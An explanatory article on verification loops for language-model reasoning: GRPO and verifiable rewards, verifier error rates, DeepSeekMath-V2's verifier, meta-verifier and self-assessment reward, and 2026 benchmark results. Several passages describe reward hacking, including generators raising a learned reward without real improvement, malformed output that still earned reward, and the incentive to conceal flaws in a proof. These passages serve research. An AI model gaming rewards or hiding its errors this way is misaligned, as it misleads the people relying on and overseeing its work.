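# Verification loops for language-model reasoning in domains without reference answers

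## What is a verification loop, and what does a reference answer do in it?

A verification loop is a procedure for improving the output of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one fragment after another. The model, called the generator, produces an answer. A verifier then examines the answer and reports any errors, and the generator revises it. The cycle repeats until the verifier finds no more errors or the loop reaches its computing limit. The verifier may be a few lines of code, a proof-checking program, another language model, or the generator itself, which is called self-verification. Developers use these loops both when a model answers a question and when they train it.

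The simplest verifier compares the output with a reference answer, a solution known in advance to be correct. Competition mathematics problems and most exam questions have reference answers. But there is none for much of the work people want language models to do, such as proving a new theorem, planning a treatment, writing an essay or choosing the next experiment. A verifier for these tasks has to check the output in another way.

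### Learning from reference answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", in ordinary text before it gives its final answer. In these steps, the model may try an approach, run into a contradiction, and go back to try another.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-documented example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave the model a template that asked for its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked fields. They rewarded it only for following the format and getting the final answer right, and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer and began to include checking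 and backtracking that nobody had explicitly taught it.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published training recipe, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from people's preferences and then scores each output. RLVR replaces that model with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, or runs the generated code against tests. Calculating the reward takes little compute and needs no human annotator.

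A reward is only a number, and a training algorithm has to turn it into a change in the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several outputs to the same question, scores each of them, and uses the group's average as the standard of comparison. The result for each output is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

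Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per question. If 4 of the 16 match the reference answer and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right output then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. On an easier question, where 12 of the 16 are right, each right output gets only about +0.58, so a right output has a stronger effect on the model when right outputs are rare. If all 16 outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

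This calculation uses only the rewards, so GRPO has no other information about which answers are correct. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

### The two jobs of a reference answer

In training, the reference answer determines the reward. Developers then test the finished model by giving it new questions and counting how many of its answers match the reference answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition. Such a figure is easy to interpret because every question has a settled answer.

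A new problem from a user usually comes without a reference answer. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* therefore classes reference answers as privileged information, which the verifier has only during training. After training, the verifier has to check a proposed solution using just the problem and the solution itself.

Without a reference answer in training, developers lose a reward that is hard to exploit. Guo and colleagues had this problem with writing, for which they could not construct a reliable rule. Developers can use a learned reward model instead, but this risks reward hacking, in which the generator raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. To limit this risk, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage of reinforcement learning.

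A missing reference answer is easier to overlook in testing than in training, because developers can still get a score from a judge, a verifier that rates quality where there is no plain right or wrong. But they lose an independent way to tell whether a higher score means better work. If the same judge rewards the model in training and grades it afterwards, a flaw in the judge will look like progress in both places. A few hundred answers that experts grade by hand may be enough for a test, though they are far too few to train on.

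Reference answers can be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing models, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. The comparison with the reference can also fail, because a program that matches strings of characters may treat "0.5" as different from "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

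### Right answers by wrong routes

Even a perfect reference answer can check only a model's conclusion, not its reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a catalogue of six ways a small model reached right answers through unsound reasoning, all of which are reinforced by a reward for the final answer. In another, the model assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the problem is about. The "miracle steps" are abrupt jumps from a confused derivation to the correct result, and memory of the answer from earlier training probably contributes to them.

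Larger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every right answer they had seen from the small model rested on unsound reasoning. On these questions, they found the same fault in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. They chose the questions to provoke this fault, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

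Yeadon and colleagues give a better idea of how often newer models make a reasoning error but still reach the right answer. They collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 154 reached the right answer. Of those, 24 contained a reasoning error. In 22 of the 24, the conclusion did not depend on the error, because the model repaired it, it concerned a side issue, or the answer came out the same regardless. In the other two, the model was right by luck. One of these questions asked, in effect, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

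For strong models and short answers, a right answer is fair evidence that the main argument holds and weaker evidence that every step does. When a problem asks for a proof, the question already states the conclusion, so reaching it is no evidence that the argument is sound. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read the proof itself.

### One turn of the loop

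Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n. The generator tries n = 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 6 and 12, and concludes that the statement always holds. The conclusion is true, but the argument covers only three of infinitely many cases.

A verifier that reads the argument returns a verdict and feedback. The verdict is the score or the decision to accept or reject, and in this case the verifier rejects the argument. The feedback is the written account of what is wrong, which here is that three examples do not establish a claim about every n. The generator receives its earlier attempt with this feedback and writes a new version. The new proof is that n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product is even. The verifier accepts this proof, and the loop ends.

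The verdict can rank candidates, stop the loop or serve as a training reward, which must be a number for GRPO. The generator uses the feedback to decide what to repair. Either can be good while the other is bad. For example, a verifier may correctly reject a flawed proof but describe an error that is not there. A generator that follows this feedback will change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

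Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, ran the same cycle at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, using versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two versions of the model then judged each proof eight times apiece, giving a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and a written critique each time. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were 1. If no proof met that standard, it took up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, attached up to eight critiques to each, and wrote 192 revisions. The process ran for at most eight rounds.

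The submitted proofs earned 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. Official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own verifier estimated a total of about 32, with the excess coming entirely from those two problems. Moshkov and colleagues use "accepted" to mean only that a proof passed this internal check, not that it is correct.

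### Four ways an answer can be missing

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, describes a project that screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. A model did the first screening, and human experts evaluated what remained. They classed 13 problems as addressed, five through seemingly new solutions and eight because a solution was already in the literature. Such problems have an answer to discover, and a competent reader can check a proposed proof without having seen another proof of the same conjecture, but few of the proposed proofs are correct.

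A task may instead have many acceptable answers. Some Sudoku grids have several solutions, and in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) checked each proposed grid against the puzzle's rules. An essay has no such rules. A reference essay would be one good essay among thousands, and similarity to it would be a poor measure of quality, so developers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria. The problem also occurs in the exact sciences. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on metal fatigue whose reference answer assumed ten million load cycles. One million is equally standard, but strict matching would have rejected an answer that assumed it.

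Experts may also disagree, and a model trained on one expert's verdicts learns that expert's opinions. They may agree more often on whether a solution is correct than on where it goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators examined 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the step where the first error occurred. In philosophy and in the assessment of research proposals, experts often disagree on the verdict itself.

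Finally, the answer may not exist until later. The outcome of a forecast, a clinical trial or a laboratory experiment can eventually show whether a model's answer was right, but it usually arrives too late to serve as a reward, because training needs large numbers of rewards quickly. Guo and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in software engineering, where evaluation took so long that they made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning.

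These cases overlap. A treatment plan can have several acceptable forms, divide the doctors who read it, and show its effects only years afterwards.

### Verifier errors and base rates

A verifier without a reference answer will make mistakes. It can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance, usually called a false positive in research papers) or reject a right one (a false rejection, usually called a false negative). The true rejection rate, often called the true negative rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects. Someone who relies on the verifier needs to know its precision instead, which is the share of accepted outputs that are right. Precision depends heavily on how many of the candidates were right to begin with.

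Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate solutions to a hard problem are right, and the verifier rejects 90% of the wrong ones and passes 95% of the right ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 117 candidates that pass are correct. Checking raises the share of correct solutions from 2% to about 16%, but most accepted solutions are still wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates had been correct, the same verifier would have passed 475 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted solutions would have been correct.

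The general formula follows from the definitions in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the rate at which the verifier passes right ones, and f the rate at which it passes wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). When p is small, this share depends mainly on f. Eliminating false rejections would raise the 16% in the example only to 17%. Raising it to 90% by lowering f alone would require the verifier to reject about 99.8% of wrong candidates.

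More attempts do not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues show that if a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution, the chance that this solution is right approaches the verifier's precision and goes no higher. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that the longer a model has failed on a problem before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is a false acceptance. A long run of failures suggests that right answers are rare. In a loop that stops at the first acceptance, a false acceptance is also final, whereas a false rejection may only lead to another round.

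Measured figures can be much better than 16%. For *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from research-level mathematics, expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proof, so at least one accepted proof in six still failed expert review.

Repeated checking can raise the share of right candidates. In the example, a second verifier with the same error rates, but with mistakes independent of the first one's, would leave about 18 right candidates and 10 wrong ones, raising the share to 65%. But it is hard to find verifiers that make independent mistakes. At the 2026 Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues had a separate jury of models grade the proofs after the event, and the jury gave too much credit on the same two problems as the system's own verifier.

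## How can a model learn to check a proof without seeing a solution?

A mathematician can often find the mistake in a proof without knowing how a correct proof would go. Shao and colleagues started from this observation when they built DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. Its verifier receives a problem, a proposed proof and a short set of scoring rules, but no reference solution. It writes feedback on the proof and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a severe gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it cannot get 1.

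### Learning to predict an expert's score

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, selection tests for national teams and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. It had no special training for this and tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs by the same three-level rules. Each training example consisted of a problem, a proof and the proof's score.

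The verifier's reward was the product of two parts:

reward = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

R_format is 1 if the analysis contains the required phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. If the experts scored a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for predicting 0, 0.5 for predicting 0.5, and 0 for predicting 1. A verifier that always predicted 0.5 would get at least 0.5 on every proof. But Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which compares several analyses of the same proof, so an analysis with a more accurate score still gets a higher advantage than those that predict 0.5.

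This reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis identifies the real error. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the experts gave it a score of 0. If the model writes one analysis that points out the division and another that wrongly rejects a true inequality, and predicts 0 in both, both earn the full reward and training makes both more probable. The problem mainly affects flawed proofs, because a model that invents a serious error in a valid proof will usually predict a low score and lose reward.

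Models often reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. The proofs were at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. On average, the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but this fell to 45% when a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections at its highest reasoning setting rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

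### Checking the verifier's complaints

Shao and colleagues responded with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the errors in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. To train it, experts rated the quality of the first verifier's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are false. It gets 1 if all of them are real, its descriptions are accurate, and its score fits the errors. In all other cases it gets 0.5. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings the same way the verifier had learned to predict proof scores.

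The researchers then continued training the verifier with a third factor in its reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

In the example, the analysis that identifies the division by zero still earns 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The one that objects to the true inequality now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. An analysis that makes both objections earns 0.5. Because the factors multiply, an analysis needs both an accurate score and good feedback to earn a high reward. Shao and colleagues also included the expert ratings of analyses in this training, so the resulting model could act as both verifier and meta-verifier.

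On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier had also supplied part of the training reward, so the rise is good evidence that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, but weaker evidence that its criticisms became more accurate. Experts would have to rate analyses from before and after the training to establish that.

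The check also can't catch errors that an analysis misses, only ones it wrongly reports. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. This does little harm during training, because R_score lowers the reward for an analysis that passes a flawed proof. But R_score requires an expert's score for the proof, which a new proof doesn't have.

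### Labelling new proofs automatically

The verifier's training data went out of date as the generator improved. Newer proofs contained subtler errors, and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing them the errors it reported. The experts' remaining task was to decide which of these errors were real, which is also the meta-verifier's task. The researchers therefore automated the whole procedure:

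1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the meta-verifier makes m separate assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed error, the proof receives the label 1.
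5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

With k = 2, for example, a proof that gets three scores of 0 receives the label 0 if the meta-verifier confirms two of the analyses behind those scores. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no label. Shao and colleagues do not give the values of n, m and k they used. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement but give no rate of agreement.

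*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) provides separate support for labelling by repetition. A model checked every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority vote became the step's label. On 75 solutions that the researchers labelled themselves, the vote matched their judgement on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Verifiers trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 at finding the first error in a solution, slightly above the 66.4 of verifiers trained on labels from a model that had seen the reference answer. That model tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. These were problems with final answers, though, and errors in their solutions may be easier to find than errors in long proofs.

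### Sixty-four analyses of one proof

On the hardest contest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 analysed each candidate proof 64 times and ended its search early only if a proof passed all 64 analyses. This repetition can make even a weak verifier very likely to catch a flaw. If each analysis has a 20% chance of catching a real flaw, and the analyses are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.8^64, or about 1 in 1.6 million.

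A rule that accepts a proof only if all 64 analyses find no errors would reject nearly all valid proofs. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a valid proof passes all 64 with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%.

The meta-verifier and the threshold k reduce this problem when the analyses serve as labels. Suppose the meta-verifier confirms 90% of real errors and 10% of false alarms, every analysis that reports an error gives a score of 0, and k is 3. If the analyses raise no false alarms on flawed proofs, the labels are as follows.

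| | Valid proof | Flawed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 1 | 72.6% | less than 0.001% |
| No label | 27.0% | 0.03% |
| Labelled 0 | 0.4% | 99.97% |

Wrong labels are now rare for both kinds of proof. About a quarter of the valid proofs have no label, which is tolerable because generating new proofs takes only computing time.

All of this depends on the analyses being independent. The 20% could be an average over two equally common kinds of flaw, one that each analysis catches 40% of the time and one that the model never notices. Then 64 analyses would miss half of the flawed proofs, and so would 6,400. The meta-verifier cannot help with these proofs, because no analysis reports a flaw for it to check. The automatic procedure would label them 1, and the next verifier would learn to treat such arguments as correct.

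### Evidence of shared blind spots

Repeated checks by one model are far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that accepted 23.0% of invalid proofs and 81.4% of valid ones in a single pass. They then accepted a proof only if all eight passes approved it. If the passes had been independent, about 1 in 130,000 invalid proofs and 19% of valid ones would have been accepted. The actual figures were 15% and 79.4%. The verifier mostly repeated its first verdict, right or wrong, so the extra passes helped much less than independent checks would have.

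Different models can partly compensate for each other's errors. Moshkov and colleagues' Olympiad system required all 16 judgments of a proof to be favourable, and they later audited that rule on 300 proofs. The judgments came from two versions of their Nemotron model, one further trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and the other by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating worked examples.

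| Judgments needed to accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The SFT version alone accepted eight wrong proofs, and the RL version rejected six of them. The original model, without either kind of further training, rejected only two. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated the strict rule's many false rejections because only a false acceptance ends the search. The rule still accepted one proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and whose conclusion is refuted by a counterexample. All three versions had given that proof full marks eight times out of eight, so more judgments from the same models would not have fixed the error. The true rate of such failures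 may be higher than the rate in the table, because a jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs were right, and an error that the jury also missed would count as a correct acceptance.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared unanimous model judgements with human ones. The researchers kept a proof for training only if five judgements from three models agreed on it. They then grouped the proofs by the source of the problem, the prompt and the model that wrote them, and had people check samples from 30 groups. They discarded 12 groups because the unanimous labels matched human judgement too rarely to pass the audit, which had a final threshold of 90%. In the 18 groups they accepted, agreement averaged 94.3%. Unanimity was therefore a reliable guide for only some kinds of proof, and human checks were needed to identify which.

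Models from different companies share errors too. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) to label every step of 200 proofs as correct or incorrect. All four mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would give an expected overlap of fewer than one proof. But some of the overlap has other causes. Three of the four models belong to one family, some proofs are harder than others, and some of the 26 labels reflect strict conventions that a reasonable reader might not apply.

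### What later verifiers kept and changed

The verifiers that followed in 2026 differ mainly in where their labels come from and in whether anything checks the feedback. Yang and colleagues dropped the meta-verifier. Their verifier gives one of two verdicts, "correct" or "incorrect", and earns its reward if the verdict matches the label. A random guess is right half the time, so training sometimes rewarded malformed text that ended in the right verdict. Once repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions appeared, the model's output often broke down within five to ten training steps. The researchers added a second model that withholds the reward from malformed text, but it does not check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis with an invented error can still earn full reward.

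The largest version's accuracy still rose, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had labelled. The human audits took less than 100 hours, while Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole training set by hand would have taken at least 1,200. A verifier of this kind may be enough for choosing the best of several finished proofs. Revising a proof also requires accurate feedback, which neither the reward nor this test measures.

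Kong and colleagues kept the reward for good feedback but gave their meta-verifier expert notes on each training proof. The experts had read each proof in full and separated errors that invalidate the argument from those that a small correction would fix. The meta-verifier compares the verifier's analysis with these notes, so unlike DeepSeek's, it can penalise the analysis for missing an error. This comparison is also an easier task, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The method requires about 2,000 expert annotations and cannot label a proof that no expert has read.

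They also tested whether rewarding feedback improves the verdicts. A verifier trained on verdicts alone rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. Shao and colleagues had found no change in accuracy from their meta-verifier. The two results are compatible, since the expert notes contain information about errors that DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not have. But the test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is four or five proofs at most. More training data had a larger effect. After the researchers added more annotated proofs, most of them flawed, the verifier accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as positive examples raised that acceptance rate to 81.4%.

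A mechanical checker can supply labels as well. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker tests every step of a proof. Mathematicians usually write in prose, and translating a finished proof into Lean is laborious. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write each step in both prose and Lean. The models did not see the checker's results, so they could not repair or hide their mistakes. The researchers labelled the first step that failed in Lean, and every step after it, as incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation. The verifier trained on them reads only the prose.

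Labels for individual steps can partly replace a meta-verifier. In this system, 70% of the verifier's reward depends on labelling the steps and 30% on the overall verdict. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Suppose a six-step proof goes wrong at step 5, so steps 5 and 6 both count as incorrect. A verifier that rejects only step 6 has a step score of 1 × 0.5 and a total reward of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The verifier therefore loses reward if it reaches the right verdict but misplaces the error, although its written reason can still be false.

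Lean's own checks are exact, but these labels can be wrong because a step can fail when its Lean version is badly written, even if the mathematics is sound. A model therefore has to judge whether the Lean version or the mathematics is at fault. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps with the two most common types of supposed mathematical error and judged 26 of them sound. Training on the labels still raised the share of 200 test proofs that a model with 4 billion parameters labelled entirely correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same model reached 60.3% when trained instead on an older set of human step labels for short solutions, though that version did better than the Lean-trained one on a test of similar short solutions. The practical gain was modest when the Lean-trained verifier chose one of 16 proofs of an Olympiad-level problem. Its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for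 a random choice.

Moshkov and colleagues followed the verifier design most closely. They kept the three scores and trained one version of their model on 236,360 examples of verification and 52,016 of meta-verification, which they generated with a newer DeepSeek model. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) moved furthest from the design in *QED-Nano*. They criticise DeepSeek's procedure as expensive, dependent on human judgement at several stages and hard to reproduce without its data. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and used a small existing model to grade proofs against it rather than training a verifier. However, they first trained their generator to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it benefited indirectly from that model's meta-verifier.

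### How well models check proofs now

Most models are much better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones. These are the results for four of the models Kong and colleagues tested on their 888 proofs.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
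| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

The researchers had selected proofs on which an earlier model gave inconsistent verdicts, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower. GPT-5.5 was stricter than Gemini and Claude, which led it to reject 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over matters such as a conventional omission or unusual but harmless notation. *LemmaBench* found the same tendency in model judges of research-level proofs, which rejected arguments over imprecisions that human readers would ignore.

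Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models on nearly 1,000 human-graded proofs of Olympiad-level problems. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and incorrect proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 85.4%, and the other three commercial models scored between 80.7% and 83.2%. About 30% of the proofs were correct, so if Fable 5.1 were equally accurate on correct and incorrect proofs, roughly 71% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

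Grading with partial credit is even harder, including for people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. They scored 0.76 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human grades that closely.

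The evidence from research-level proofs is encouraging but limited. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test built from theorems in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 judgments pass it. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. But even if one accepted proof in four were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 6% of the time.

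Tests of this kind need proofs that are known to be right or wrong, and refuted conjectures are an easy source of wrong ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* asks models to prove conjectures that recent papers have refuted, so any proof they claim must contain an error, even if nobody has found it. The benchmark is meant to test generators, but the false proofs it collects would also show whether a verifier misses errors that other models also miss.

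## How is a generator trained to check its own work before answering?

A generator that notices its own mistakes can fix them before it answers, but for years, simply asking a model to check its work was a poor way to get it to do this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the reference answer to decide when to stop, which kept the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. A model working on a new problem has no reference answer to use this way.

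Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve puzzles and planning problems and check its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. Accuracy rose from 40% to 55% in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, but fell in the other three tasks. In graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour, it fell from 16% to 2%, largely because of faulty checking. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop usually discarded a correct solution and ended on a worse one. When an exact program checked the colourings instead, GPT-4's accuracy reached 38%.

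Reinforcement learning produced the first clear improvement. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on pairs of attempts at the same problem, a method they called SCoRe. Rewarding a correct second attempt was not enough, because the model could earn that reward by getting the first attempt right and leaving it alone. They therefore began by training the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's. Then they trained both attempts, with a bonus for the second:

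bonus = α × (second attempt's reward − first attempt's reward)

If α is 2, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one. On competition problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second before training, and 60.0% and 64.4% afterwards. Most of the improvement at the second attempt came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The bonus could in principle encourage deliberately wrong first attempts, but first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without it.

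Newer models gain more from an unaided second look, though not everywhere. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared first and revised answers from 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on problems of causal inference. The models did not all follow the same procedure, so these counts give only a rough picture. The net effect depends on three quantities:

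change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Here a is the initial accuracy, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The higher a is, the better the check must be for revision to break even. With a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 points, while one that starts at 90% loses half a point.

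The larger change since 2024 is that models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check their work and backtrack before answering, just from being rewarded for correct final answers. For proofs, DeepSeek's researchers found they had to train self-assessment directly.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

Shao and colleagues first trained DeepSeekMath-V2's generator on the verifier's score for each proof. The generator could repair a proof when the verifier identified the flaw. But when they prompted it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

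They then made the self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof, followed by a self-analysis in the verifier's format that ends in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier scores the proof, and the meta-verifier rates the self-analysis. The reward combines the two:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

R_self = (1 − |self-score − verifier's score|) × R_meta

R_proof is the verifier's score, and R_format and R_meta work as they do in the verifier's reward. The table shows the highest reward the generator can earn in each case.

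| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the accurate self-score gets the highest reward. A flawed proof gets no reward if the generator presents it as correct, but 0.24 if the generator admits the flaw. A correct proof still gets 0.76 even if the generator wrongly calls it flawed, more than three times the reward for admitting a real flaw.

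The reward also favours repairing errors before answering, because it applies only to the final response, not to the reasoning before it. If the generator finds a fatal flaw in its draft, it earns 0 for concealing the flaw and 0.24 for reporting it. If it attempts a repair that works 30% of the time, and reports the flaw whenever the repair fails, it earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.24, or about 0.47 on average. The attempt takes only computing time, so the best strategy is to keep finding and repairing errors until no more progress is possible. The generator is instructed to do this. Its instructions also include the scoring rules, permission to report problems it could not solve, and the warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

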